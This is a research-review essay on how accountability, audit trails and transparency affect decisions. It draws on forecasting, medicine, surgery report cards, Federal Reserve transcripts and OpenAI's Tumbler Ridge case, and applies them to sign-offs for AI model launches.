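The experiment in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) comes closer to working life, because participants knew broadly what counted as good process and had ten months to learn from their mistakes. From August 2014 to June 2015, 1,850 people in a forecasting tournament predicted world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. They could answer up to 137 questions and revise their probabilities until each question closed. All had learned the same forecasting guidelines, such as checking how often similar events had happened. Earlier years of the tournament had shown that this training improved accuracy.

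Chang and colleagues randomly assigned people to be judged by one of three standards. They judged the outcome group on accuracy alone. The process group received a monthly score out of 100. Half of the score came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and following links to news stories, and half came from trained forecasters' ratings of their written reasons. Accuracy and process counted equally for a hybrid group.

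Accuracy was measured with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast probability and what happened for each possible outcome. If a forecaster gives an event a 75% chance and it happens, her score is 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 2.

| Standard | Brier score of the group's average forecast (lower is better) | How often a reader changed a forecast after reading the reasons |
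|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Hybrid | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |

The outcome group was the most accurate. Individual forecasters in the outcome and process groups did about equally well on early questions, but those in the outcome group did better on later ones. Chang and colleagues suggest that people held accountable for results felt freer to experiment, while those held accountable for their process kept to the guidelines. That explanation doesn't fit well with another finding, that people in all three groups who said they used the guidelines more were also more accurate. A separate group with no accountability did much worse, at 0.41, but its members also received no feedback and joined the experiment in a different way.

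The process group's written reasons persuaded readers more often. When readers changed their forecasts, they moved closer to the truth 85% of the time, whichever group's reasons they had read. A duty to explain a decision may therefore help colleagues who have to build on it later. But the people who wrote the most persuasive reasons were not the best forecasters, so an auditor can't assume from a convincing sign-off that its writer judged the risk well.

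Chang and colleagues point out that their tournament was well suited to learning from outcomes. Every question had a clear answer, and forecasters in the outcome group received accuracy scores about three times a month. An AI lab trying to prevent a catastrophe gets no comparable feedback.

### How little a run of safe launches reveals

Suppose that each launch of a new model carries an independent 1% risk of catastrophe. The chance that ten launches in a row are safe is 0.99^10, or about 90%, so a lab that took this risk every time would usually have what looks like a good record after ten launches. Over 100 launches, however, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63%.

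A lab that took a tenth of the risk would be hard to tell apart from this one for a long time.

| Number of launches | Chance that all are safe at 1% risk each | Chance that all are safe at 0.1% risk each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 61% | 95% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 300 | 5% | 74% |

If a regulator thinks a lab is equally likely to belong in either column, ten safe launches raise the probability that it is the safer lab only from 50% to 52%. An unbroken safe record would be surprising for a lab with a 1% risk only after about 300 launches, which would take thirty years at ten major launches a year. By then the models would have changed so much that the regulator could infer little about the next launch from the early ones.

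Outcomes are even less useful for judging a decision not to launch. As Tetlock and Mellers observe, a sound warning can look mistaken because people acted on it, and nobody can check a forecast about a policy that was never adopted. If the head of safety delays the launch for language tests and the engineers fix a weakness, nothing bad happens and the delay may look like a waste of time.

Smaller outcomes are more common and can provide some feedback. At sign-off, the head of safety could write down how many attacks he expects to get past the filter in the first month, and the lab could score his forecast as Chang and colleagues did. This would test only part of his judgement, since someone who predicts common failures well may still predict rare disasters badly.

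People can also game such scores. Tetlock and Mellers describe how the food company H. J. Heinz paid division managers bonuses only if earnings had risen since the previous year. The managers produced steady growth by changing the timing of shipments and paying early for services, which hurt the company as a whole. Tetlock and Mellers expect that intelligence managers could inflate their accuracy by taking on more easy questions, and a safety team could do the same.

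### Judging old decisions after an accident

Critics could easily read too much into a catastrophe at a lab, though it would give them much stronger evidence than a run of safe launches. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision as worse because it turned out badly, even if it was reasonable at the time. Baron and Hershey (1988) found this bias in five studies with undergraduates, reported in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*. In one case, a 55-year-old man had stopped working because of chest pain. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His doctor decided to operate. Participants rated the decision higher if they read that the operation had succeeded than if they read that the man had died, although the risk was 8% either way. Outcomes affected participants' ratings even though they said, when asked, that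 outcomes should not.

These participants understood that they had all the relevant information the doctor had. An auditor with a perfect audit trail would be in the same position, so a more complete record won't remove the bias by itself. A permanent record also lets people judge a decision many years later, and they are most likely to open an old file when something has gone wrong. The decision to allow thirty days for more language tests will look negligent if an attacker gets past the filter in French, but like a sensible compromise if nobody does.

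Still, an accident justifies some loss of confidence. Baron and Hershey stated the 8% risk as a fact, but nobody knows the true risk of launching a new model. In the earlier example, a catastrophe within ten launches is almost ten times as likely at the lab with the 1% risk as at the safer one. An accident should make a regulator doubt a lab's risk estimates, but it doesn't show that the reasoning behind a particular sign-off was careless. To judge that reasoning fairly, auditors could grade it soon after each launch, before anyone knows how the launch turned out, and keep the grade with the file.

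### Can reviewers recognise good reasoning?

Early grading helps only if the graders can tell good reasoning from bad. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a related skill, choosing between two proposals for AI safety research. On 92 pairs, humans matched the experts' labels an estimated 77% of the time, and the best AI model matched them 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. For now, a lab would be unwise to leave this kind of judgement to a model.

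A reviewer who is right 77% of the time is useful but makes a lot of mistakes. If three such reviewers made mistakes independently, the majority would be right about 87% of the time. Colleagues who share training and assumptions tend to make the same mistakes, so a lab that chose all three from one team would gain less. The 77% also measures only agreement with experts, who can be wrong themselves.

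Auditing a safety case is a different task and possibly a harder one. The auditor usually has a single file, with no alternative to compare it with, and the people who wrote it want her to agree. The TASTE result doesn't show how often she would notice a serious gap. A lab could find out by removing something important from an old safety case, such as the evidence on other languages, and counting how many reviewers ask for it.

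## When do people choose what is easiest to defend?

A person makes a defensive decision when they reject the option they think is best in favour of one that would be easier to explain if something went wrong. This depends on what the person privately believed, so a defensive decision and an honest mistake can look identical in a file. Researchers therefore ask people about their motives in confidence, or change how much blame people face and observe what they choose.

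### A drug that would save more lives than it cost

In *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims*, Tetlock and Boettger (1994) asked people whether a drug was acceptable for the US market. They varied the drug's expected side effects and benefits, whether it was already on sale, and whether participants felt accountable for their decision.

Participants were more willing to accept a drug with lower risks and greater benefits. They were especially unwilling to accept risk when they felt accountable and the drug was not yet on sale. When a new drug carried a moderate or high risk, accountable participants were especially likely to put off the decision or pass it to someone else, even though the drug would have saved many more people than it killed.

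Tetlock and Boettger think two causes reinforce each other: loss aversion (the tendency to mind a loss more than one values an equal gain) and fear of blame. If an official approves a drug and it kills people, their families know whom to blame, but if the official delays it, the patients who die of the disease may never learn that the drug would have saved them.

The accountable participants who faced a risky new drug also thought about it in more complex ways. In Tetlock's 1989 experiment on political opinions, complex thinking was a sign of self-criticism, but here it accompanied delay and buck-passing. A file containing many carefully weighed considerations could therefore come from someone working towards a decision or from someone avoiding one.

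Tetlock and Boettger warn against simply calling this pattern a bias, because a choice that looks irrational in one ethical or political framework can look reasonable in another. Someone who only counts lives would approve the drug, while someone who thinks causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one might hold it back even if they never thought about blame. A drug agency might also worry that if a new drug caused a few deaths, it would lose the public trust it needs to approve others.

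The experiment suggests that reviewers at an AI lab may judge the same risk differently before and after a launch. In the invented release, the head of safety postponed the language tests until after the launch. Had testers found a serious weakness beforehand, he could have held the model back and left things as they were. If they find it afterwards, he would have to withdraw a product that customers already use, so he might tolerate a risk he would have refused a month earlier.

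### What managers say about their own decisions

*C. Y. A* (Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer, 2018) surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration about their ten most important decisions of the past year. On average, managers said that 2.5 of the ten had a defensive component. Four in five reported at least one, and 17% said that at least half of their decisions were defensive.

Artinger and colleagues consider these figures conservative. People tend to under-report such behaviour, and managers who expected embarrassing answers from their staff may not have passed on the invitation. But the wording may have raised the figures. Participants read that defensive decisions were frequent before they were asked about their own, and a decision can have "a defensive component" even if self-protection was a minor motive. The survey is better evidence that defensive decisions were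 common than of exactly how common they were.

Many of the managers also described a defensive decision. Of the 298 relevant examples, 35% involved avoiding conflict and 19% giving in to pressure from superiors. One manager kept a senior colleague in a team despite expecting this to do serious damage, and reported that parts of the service had stalled for 16 months. Another hired an internal candidate because superiors wanted it, although an outsider was better qualified. Most managers did not see legal consequences as an important reason for such decisions.

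If AI labs are similar, staff may make defensive decisions mainly because of how people inside the lab will judge them. Outside readers could then help. For example, a head of safety under pressure to launch could tell the chief executive that an embedded evaluator will ask why the lab ignored the red-team report.

People can also use outside readers to deflect blame. Artinger and colleagues describe managers who hire a consulting firm after making up their minds, so they can blame it if the plan fails. A lab could use an outside evaluator in the same way, and its own reviewers might then examine the safety case less carefully.

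Managers whose teams treated failures as something to learn from reported fewer defensive decisions (a correlation of −0.31), as did managers who spoke up more to their superiors (−0.15). Together with the other factors in the survey, these explained only about 13% of the variation between managers. The survey also can't show what caused what, since managers who often make defensive decisions may come to see their teams as less forgiving.

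A later experiment in *Coping with Uncertainty* (Artinger, 2025) gives some support to the idea that the team matters. It presented 315 managers with scenarios that varied in leadership and in psychological safety, which is a team's shared belief that its members can admit mistakes and raise problems without punishment. Managers made significantly more defensive choices when psychological safety was low and the leader was not open and principled. An open and principled leader could make up for low psychological safety but made no further difference where people already felt safe. The same sign-off form might therefore encourage honesty in one lab and self-protection in another, depending on how each lab treated the last person who signed off on a bad decision.

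### Doctors whose patients cannot sue

In a survey that Artinger and colleagues cite, 93% of US doctors said they practised some form of defensive medicine, such as ordering scans that patients didn't need. That figure is weak evidence of how much care is defensive, because it would include a doctor who orders one unnecessary scan a year.

*Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) used an unusual rule in the US military's health system to estimate how much care doctors provide to protect themselves from lawsuits. Active-duty patients cannot sue over negligent care from military doctors on a base. Family members treated on the base can sue, and so can active-duty patients treated at civilian hospitals.

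Military and civilian hospitals may differ in other ways, so Frakes and Gruber used patients who could sue in both places to estimate and adjust for those differences. They also studied closures of base hospitals, which moved many active-duty patients from doctors they couldn't sue to doctors they could. According to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary of an earlier version of the study, the data covered nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013. With either method, patients who couldn't sue received about 5% less inpatient care. They also had 22% less diagnostic testing.

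Frakes and Gruber found no evidence that these patients died or returned to hospital more often, though they did not consider this conclusive. If the finding holds, the threat of lawsuits led to many extra tests with little measurable benefit.

Artinger and colleagues also quote a report on doctors' views that put defensive medicine at 30% of US health spending, far above the 5%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Frakes and Gruber measured only inpatient care. Doctors who are immune from lawsuits still answer to their superiors, so the study captures only the effect of lawsuit risk, not of accountability as a whole. NBER adds that military doctors are more likely to be salaried and that active-duty patients are healthier than most people, so the effect could differ elsewhere.

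Evidence from civilian emergency departments is similar but weaker. *Association of physician malpractice claims rates with admissions for low-risk chest pain* compared US states between 2008 and 2017 and found that doctors admitted more patients with low-risk chest pain where malpractice claims were more common. States differ in many other ways, and because both rates fell over the period, a shared trend may explain part of the link.

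These studies don't show that AI labs would waste money on defensive tests. An extra scan may add little in a hospital that already scans most patients, but the language tests missing from the invented release could have revealed a serious weakness. A head of safety who ordered them only to protect himself would still have improved the decision. Legal risk may also have effects that can't be seen in hospital spending, such as discouraging people from writing warnings down.

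### Surgeons with published death rates

In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass surgery. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania published both that November. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons often know things about a patient that the adjustment misses. A surgeon could therefore improve their rating by operating on patients with better chances.

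Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) looked for this in *Is More Information Better?* by comparing elderly patients in the two states with those elsewhere between 1987 and 1994. Surgeons can choose whom to operate on but not who has a heart attack, so heart attack patients gave the researchers a picture of the people who might need surgery, whether or not they got it.

After the report cards appeared, the patients who had bypasses in the two states were less seriously ill than before, relative to those in other states, by about 4% to 5% on measures of earlier hospital use. Heart attack patients showed no such change. The share of heart attack patients who had a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from about 13%, and the whole increase was among the less seriously ill. Patients also waited longer, as fewer had a bypass within a day of arriving. This resembles the delay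 in the drug experiment, though the data can't show what the doctors were thinking.

Sicker patients did worse. The share who returned to hospital with heart failure rose by a little over two percentage points, from 9.4%, and the share who had another heart attack rose by about half a point, from 5.5%. The evidence on deaths among these patients is less clear, because deaths rose significantly if the researchers assumed that New York's report cards took effect in 1993, but not if they assumed 1991. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had done more harm than good, at least in the short run.

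Earlier studies had instead found dramatic improvements in the quality of care in New York. Others described how this could happen, with poorly rated hospitals changing how they treated patients and highly rated ones attracting more of them. Dranove and colleagues object that the favourable studies looked only at people who had surgery. If surgeons turn away the sickest patients, the death rate among those they operate on falls even if nobody operates any better.

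Some of the results were good, however. Teaching hospitals in the two states treated more of the seriously ill heart attack patients, which suggests that some patients found hospitals better suited to them. The data end in 1994, too early to show whether surgeons improved over a longer period.

Auditors of AI labs could face the same selection problem. If they examine only models that went through a full review, a lab could improve its record by calling a troublesome model a minor update and skipping the review. To detect this, auditors would need a list of every model the lab released or considered releasing, including those without a safety case.

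### Blame can lead to too much caution or too little

In these studies, people who feared blame delayed drugs, ordered extra tests and chose lower-risk patients. But a simple calculation shows that the cautious choice isn't always the safest one for the decision-maker.

Suppose that a launch that goes wrong would do 100 units of harm in total to everyone affected, and that delaying the launch would do 3 units. If the probability of the launch going wrong is *p*, its expected harm is 100*p*, so launching is better when *p* is below 3%.

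The head of safety may instead care about how much blame he will get. He expects 10 units of blame if the launch does harm, and 0.1 if he delays it, because his colleagues will complain for a week. If the probability of harm is *p*, he minimises his expected blame by launching only when 10*p* is less than 0.1, which means a risk below 1%. In a company where delay annoys the chief executive and costs the head of safety a bonus, his blame for delay might be 0.5, which would raise his personal threshold to 5%.

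| Risk of harm | Better choice overall | Less blame if delay costs him 0.1 | Less blame if delay costs him 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Launch | Launch | Launch |
| 2% | Launch | Delay | Launch |
| 4% | Delay | Delay | Launch |
| 6% | Delay | Delay | Delay |

Approvers at both kinds of company act defensively, but they make opposite mistakes. When the risk is 2%, the first kind of company delays a model it should launch, and when the risk is 4%, the second kind launches a model it should delay.

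The threshold is the blame for delay divided by the blame for harm, so an audit trail that doubled both would leave the decision unchanged. If it doubled only the blame for harm, because the approver's name would now be on the file, the threshold in the second company would fall from 5% to 2.5%, close to the correct 3%. In the first company, it would fall from 1% to 0.5%, making an already overcautious approver more cautious. A lab or regulator would need to know whether approvers are already too cautious or not cautious enough before it could predict whether a named sign-off would help.

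Most approvers also care about the harm itself. If the head of safety adds a tenth of the overall loss to the blame, harm counts as 10 + 10 = 20 and delay as 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 in the first company. His threshold is then 2%, halfway between the blame-minimising threshold and the correct one. In the second company, the same calculation gives 4%.

In practice an approver has to estimate the risk, so he can also act defensively by adjusting his estimate. An approver in the second company who suspects a 4% risk might write down 2%, and his decision would then look sensible in the file.

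Artinger and colleagues give an example of defensive risk-taking from before the 2008 financial crisis. A manager who thought an investment was overpriced might still have bought it because everyone else was buying. If the price fell, all the buyers would have shared the embarrassment, while a manager who stayed out of a rising market would have had to explain that decision alone. Approvers at AI labs could face a similar temptation when a competitor launches first. The competitor's launch makes a delay harder to justify and a harmful launch easier to excuse, and both raise the approver's personal threshold for delaying.

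### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, nine people, including the attacker, died in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had closed the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police. This was a safety decision under uncertainty in which either choice could have caused harm, although it concerned a user rather than a model launch.

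O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, described how the company handled a school shooting suspect's account in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to determine whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to alert the police. The company banned the account but "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that would have met its threshold for a referral. *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*, a syndicated news report carried by AM 920 The Answer, gives the threshold as an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting, which the police confirmed.

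None of this shows that the decision was defensive. Showing that would require evidence that the people responsible thought a referral was the best option and decided against it to protect themselves. OpenAI's stated reason is that the case did not meet its threshold, and O'Leary says the company also has to protect the privacy of people who use its products responsibly. A company could sincerely prefer a high threshold, since a mistaken referral can send police to the home of someone who was writing a crime novel. Outcome bias also makes it hard to judge the decision fairly after the attack.

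O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its referral criteria more flexible, because a user may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account if the company discovered it today. OpenAI had begun to revise the criteria with mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts "several months" before the letter, which O'Leary sent 16 days after the shooting. The revision therefore began before the attack, so the public anger that followed can't fully explain it.

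Pressure on OpenAI increased afterwards. Canadian officials summoned its safety team and threatened regulation if the company did not make changes, according to the German broadcaster DW. In the letter, O'Leary promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. The attacker had opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the attacker's name became public.

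In April, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) kept "an imminent and credible risk" as the standard for notifying the police, but the evidence that can meet it has changed. Trained staff review flagged conversations in context. More serious cases go to a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria and, in difficult cases, advice from mental health and behavioural experts. The Next Web (2026) pointed out the same month that the changes were voluntary and that OpenAI could reverse them at any time, because Canada had no law requiring AI companies to report threats.

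Going by the blame example, a company in this position would refer more people whether or not its old threshold was too high, because after a massacre a missed referral can bring lawsuits and government threats, while most needless referrals never reach the news. More referrals could therefore be a sound correction, a defensive reaction or some of each. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026 but gave no earlier figure for comparison. To judge the new rules, outsiders would need to know how many referrals the company made before, how many flagged accounts it decided not to refer, and how often the police found a real threat. OpenAI plans to publish regular reports from early 2027, which could include some of this.

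Outsiders are also still fighting OpenAI for records of the original case. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September, and its attorney general said the company had refused to share the attacker's chat history with the province (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). In October, OpenAI challenged the provincial privacy commissioner's order to produce documents related to the shooting, as The Canadian Press (2026) reported in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*. A California judge has now ordered the release of the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026).

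The conversations will help the public judge what warning signs the reviewers could have found, but not which ones they noticed or why the company decided against a referral. Only notes and messages from June 2025 could show that, if anyone wrote the reasons down.

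## How do people behave when their work and discussions are recorded?

Researchers can rarely compare what people say on the record with what they say in private, because private discussions usually leave no transcript. The US Federal Reserve is an exception. For years, members of its interest-rate committee believed that nobody outside would ever read their exact words, while staff transcribed the meetings and kept the transcripts. After the members found out, they kept meeting in much the same format, so economists could compare the discussions before and after.

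### The Federal Reserve's archived transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee meets eight times a year to set US interest rates. Its 19 members are seven governors in Washington and the presidents of 12 regional banks. All of them join the discussion, but only 12 members can vote at any one time. From the mid-1970s, staff taped the meetings to help them write the minutes, and members believed the staff then erased the tapes. Staff did record over them, but first they typed a nearly word-for-word transcript and archived a copy.

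Most members of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) learned during a conference call on 15 October 1993 that transcripts of their past meetings had been kept, according to *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018). Congressman Henry Gonzalez was then pressing the Federal Reserve to be more open. Alan Greenspan, the committee chairman, warned Congress that members would stop testing half-formed ideas if they expected the transcripts to be published, leaving "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and in February 1995 it formally adopted the same rule for new ones.

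The change wasn't randomly assigned, but it has an advantage over most changes in record-keeping because the committee didn't adopt it in response to how its discussions were going, and most members had no warning. When Hansen and colleagues excluded the four members who had found out earlier in 1993, the estimated effects tended to be larger.

### Did members object less?

The committee's members disagree more often than their votes show. In *The FOMC*, Meade (2005) used the transcripts to count how often members objected in discussion. They disagreed with Greenspan's proposed interest rate about 30% of the time, but only 7.5% of official votes were dissents. Greenspan's proposals nearly always passed unchanged. Meade also cites a study of the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, which found that judges dissented in 40% of votes at their private conferences and 9% of official decisions.

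The hidden disagreements were often about facts. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025), policymakers who seem to differ in their tolerance for inflation often differ in how many jobs they think would be lost by bringing it down. An outsider who read only the votes would have missed this uncertainty, just as one who reads only the sign-off in the invented release would miss the argument about languages.

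In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, Meade and Stasavage (2008) compared meetings before and after members came to expect publication, and found that members became less willing to voice dissent in discussion. They reasoned that members who care about their careers may not want outsiders to see them take an unpopular position. In an earlier version (2004), they report this effect for both the current interest rate and the committee's "bias", its leaning on future policy.

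A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a change in the economy that gave members less to argue about. Members could also have moved their arguments into private conversations before the meeting, so that the transcripts showed less disagreement even though members were just as frank. Greenspan did visit individual governors in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. To check whether such visits could explain their own results, Hansen and colleagues left out the governors and studied only the regional presidents, who worked in other cities. The main results became stronger, so private talks with governors are unlikely to account for them.

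### What newcomers did differently

Hansen and colleagues used software to measure how the 19 members serving in late 1993 spoke in the four years before and after the change. They analyzed two parts of each meeting separately. In the first, members gave prepared views on the economy. In the second, Greenspan proposed a policy and the others responded.

After the change, members used 53% more numbers in their prepared remarks. When they discussed Greenspan's proposal, they spoke 30% more words but made 16% fewer separate statements and asked 29% fewer questions, so the debate became more like a series of speeches. Some of this shift may only be apparent, because the Federal Reserve also began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993 and may have removed brief interruptions.

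To deal with this problem, Hansen and colleagues compared newcomers with veterans. Editing or a recession should affect both groups, but newcomers have more to prove to outsiders, so publication should affect them more. The table shows how much more newcomers' behaviour changed than that of colleagues with 20 more years at the Federal Reserve, as a percentage of the committee's average before the publication policy changed.

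| Measure | Prepared remarks on the economy | Discussion of Greenspan's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers used | +48% | +78% |
| Separate statements | No clear difference | −34% |
| Questions asked | No clear difference | −52% |
| Estimated probability of not dissenting | Not measured | +3.5% |

Newcomers also covered a wider range of subjects in their prepared remarks and a narrower range when they responded to Greenspan. Hansen and colleagues conclude that publication made newcomers prepare better and conform more.

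The evidence for better preparation is weaker than the 48% suggests. When Hansen and colleagues repeated the analysis using a false date for the change, October 1990, newcomers' use of numbers in prepared remarks appeared to rise by a similar amount, although this estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The evidence on dissent is also modest, and the sharp fall in questions is the more striking result. The 3.5% comes from a statistical model that uses the subjects a member discussed to estimate how likely that member was to disagree. When Hansen and colleagues used the hand-coded record of objections instead, the difference between newcomers and veterans was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant.

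Hansen and colleagues tested whether publication did more good than harm by measuring how often the subjects one member raised came up later in other members' remarks. Newcomers gained influence by this measure. From one meeting to the next, their influence on Greenspan rose 1.6% to 12.4% more than veterans' did, depending on the method. The researchers take this to mean that the benefits of preparation outweighed the harm from conformity.

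That conclusion is open to doubt, because a newcomer who repeats the chairman's favourite subjects will look influential if the chairman returns to them at the next meeting. The objection is weaker within a single meeting, where newcomers gave their prepared remarks before Greenspan made his proposal. Their influence on the committee rose there too, by 1.8% to 6.7%. The study didn't test whether the committee set better interest rates as a result.

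If AI labs are similar, a new researcher at a recorded launch meeting might bring better figures from the tests the lab has run, but be less likely to ask about tests it hasn't run. In the invented release, people learned that the language tests were missing because a researcher raised it in a chat channel. The Federal Reserve's experience also suggests that people may speak differently even if no one will read the record for years, since members changed how they spoke for an audience five years away.

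### Why seeing a decision can make it worse

*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) explains mathematically why an expert might ignore good evidence when someone is watching. An expert whose boss sees only the consequences of his decision has a reason to get the answer right. If she also sees the decision itself, he may choose whatever a capable expert would be most likely to choose, even when his own evidence points the other way.

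Prat's numerical example can be adapted to safety reviewers. Suppose that half of all models are dangerous and half of all reviewers are good. Good reviewers always recognise a dangerous model but can only guess about a safe one, while poor reviewers guess every time. Reviewers don't know which kind they are. Good reviewers therefore see signs of danger in 75% of models and poor reviewers in 50%, so a warning makes a reviewer look capable.

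If the boss assumes that a reviewer's verdict is honest and later learns the truth about the model, she will estimate how likely the reviewer is to be good.

| Reviewer's verdict | Model proves dangerous | Model proves safe |
|---|---|---|
| "Dangerous" | 67% | 50% |
| "Safe" | 0% | 50% |

A reviewer who says "dangerous" never looks worse than one who says "safe", and sometimes looks much better, so he has a reason to call every model dangerous. He would then be right only half the time, and his boss would learn nothing about his ability. If she could see only whether he was right, he would do best to follow his evidence, and would be right 62.5% of the time. If good reviewers were better at recognising safe models, he would have the opposite incentive, because clearing a model would look clever.

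Prat argues for secrecy only in some cases. If a reviewer looks about equally capable whichever verdict he gives, he has little reason to be dishonest, and the boss learns more about him by seeing his decisions. Openness also works better when the consequences are likely to become known, because a reviewer who ignores his evidence then risks being proved wrong. Prat therefore suggests that organisations should generally not reveal decisions before anyone can see their consequences. Sweden, for example, doesn't give citizens a right to information about a public decision until the government has implemented it.

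This advice is hard to apply to AI labs. A run of safe launches reveals little about whether a lab takes too much risk, so by Prat's reasoning, its reviewers would have a stronger incentive to conform if outsiders saw their decisions. But if outsiders can't see those decisions, they have almost nothing to judge the lab by. Prat's model also leaves out effort, so it can't show whether reviewers would prepare more carefully if they were observed, as newcomers at the Federal Reserve may have done.

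Fox and Van Weelden (2012) point out in *Costly transparency* that even revealing the consequences of decisions can do harm if some mistakes are much worse than others. An expert who wants events to prove him right will choose the more likely answer. In the earlier example about blame, delay was the better choice whenever the risk of harm was above 3%. If the risk is 4%, an approver who cares only about being right will still call the model safe and launch it, because he will be right 96% of the time.

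### Two voters and an observer

Prat's model has a single expert, but labs often make launch decisions in groups. In *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, Fehrler and Hughes (2018) studied group decisions in an experiment with 132 students in Zurich. The students worked in threes, with two committee members and one observer. The committee decided whether a hidden jar was red or blue, and each member saw one ball. A quarter of the members were well informed, meaning their ball always matched the jar's color. For the rest, it matched 55% of the time. Members knew how well informed they were.

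The two members told each other which colour they had seen, chatted for 90 seconds and voted. The committee chose red if both voted red, and blue otherwise. The observer then learned the jar's true colour and estimated how likely each member was to be well informed. Members earned more when this estimate was higher, and earned nothing directly for a correct decision.

Fehrler and Hughes varied how much the observer saw. An earlier version of the paper, Fehrler and Hughes (2016), gives the share of committees that chose the wrong colour.

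| What the observer saw | Wrong when the jar was blue | Wrong when the jar was red | Wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The committee's decision | 28.3% | 25.8% | 27.0% |
| The decision and each member's vote | 15.5% | 46.1% | 30.8% |
| The decision, the votes and the discussion | 15.8% | 50.7% | 33.3% |

The overall increase from 27.0% to 33.3% is small enough to be due to chance. The changes for each colour are much clearer, and the discussions show how they came about. When the observer could see everything, 51% of the members who claimed to be well informed were lying, compared with less than 1% when the observer saw only the decision. Poorly informed members also became reluctant to change their votes. If a partner claimed to be well informed and named the other colour, they always switched when the observer couldn't see them do it, but only about 47% of the time when the observer could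 see everything. Switching would have shown that they weren't sure. Since both members had to agree on red, committees whose members stuck to different colours ended up with blue.

These results support Prat's general point. The observer always learned the true colour, so the only difference was how much of the decision-making the observer could see. When the observer could see more, members shared less reliable information. But while Prat's expert chooses what a capable person would be expected to choose, many members stuck to what they had already said, which is closer to defensive bolstering.

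Fehrler and Hughes's theory predicted that members would speak honestly if the observer could see their votes but not their conversation, but 19% of the well-informed members misled their partners about the colour they had seen. One likely reason is that these members wanted to stand out as the ones who had voted correctly. A lab that keeps its safety meetings private but publishes each reviewer's vote might therefore not get frank discussion.

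The effect of observation also depends on what happens when the group can't agree. Suppose reviewers behaved like these students. If a lab launches a model only when every reviewer approves, outside observation would lead to fewer mistaken launches and about twice as many mistaken delays. If the lab launches unless every reviewer agrees to stop, observation would lead it to launch about twice as many dangerous models. The invented release is closer to the second case, because the lab had set a launch date before testing began.

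### Police officers with body cameras

Recording people may also change their behavior very little. In a Washington, DC, study published in 2019, Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock randomly assigned more than 2,000 police officers to work with or without body cameras. The cameras had no detectable effect on civilian complaints or documented uses of force.

The cameras may have had an effect that the trial didn't detect. Officers without cameras often worked near colleagues who wore them, and bystanders could film anyone with a phone, so the comparison group may also have felt watched. Complaints and official reports can also miss small changes in how officers speak to people.

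Who looks at the recordings may explain the contrast with the Federal Reserve. Committee members knew the public would be able to read everything they said, with their names attached, whereas a police officer could reasonably expect nobody to watch the footage of an ordinary shift. If so, a lab that stores thousands of hours of meeting recordings that auditors are unlikely to open should expect little change in behaviour.

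### What people who work with algorithms report

In the record-keeping survey by Chappidi and colleagues, 58 of the 100 respondents said that record-keeping had changed their organisation. Of those 58, 50 called the changes positive, mentioning better compliance, greater efficiency and improved wellbeing. But fewer than a quarter of all respondents had seen employees change their behaviour, and about as many reported resistance or evasion.

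One respondent described bulk changes that people reversed once the audit was over. An auditor could easily have missed them because the file would have looked in order at the time. The tamper-evident log that Ojewale and colleagues proposed would reveal such edits, but not an entry that was false from the start.

Some of the resistance may have been to surveillance rather than to explaining decisions. In 47% of the organisations, managers used the records to monitor or improve staff performance. Respondents described colleagues who became less active or depressed, and one mentioned an "Orwellian feeling". A lab that used its safety records to decide bonuses could provoke the same reaction, even among staff who would happily explain their reasoning to an auditor. Resistance may fade, though. One respondent said evasion was a huge problem at first and that some people still tried it occasionally.

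The percentages are a poor guide to how common these effects are. Chappidi and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays research participants, and relied on the participants' own accounts of their jobs and workplaces. A manager who introduced a record-keeping system may overrate its benefits, and respondents may never notice employees who successfully evade one. The survey also didn't compare these workplaces with similar organisations that kept fewer records.

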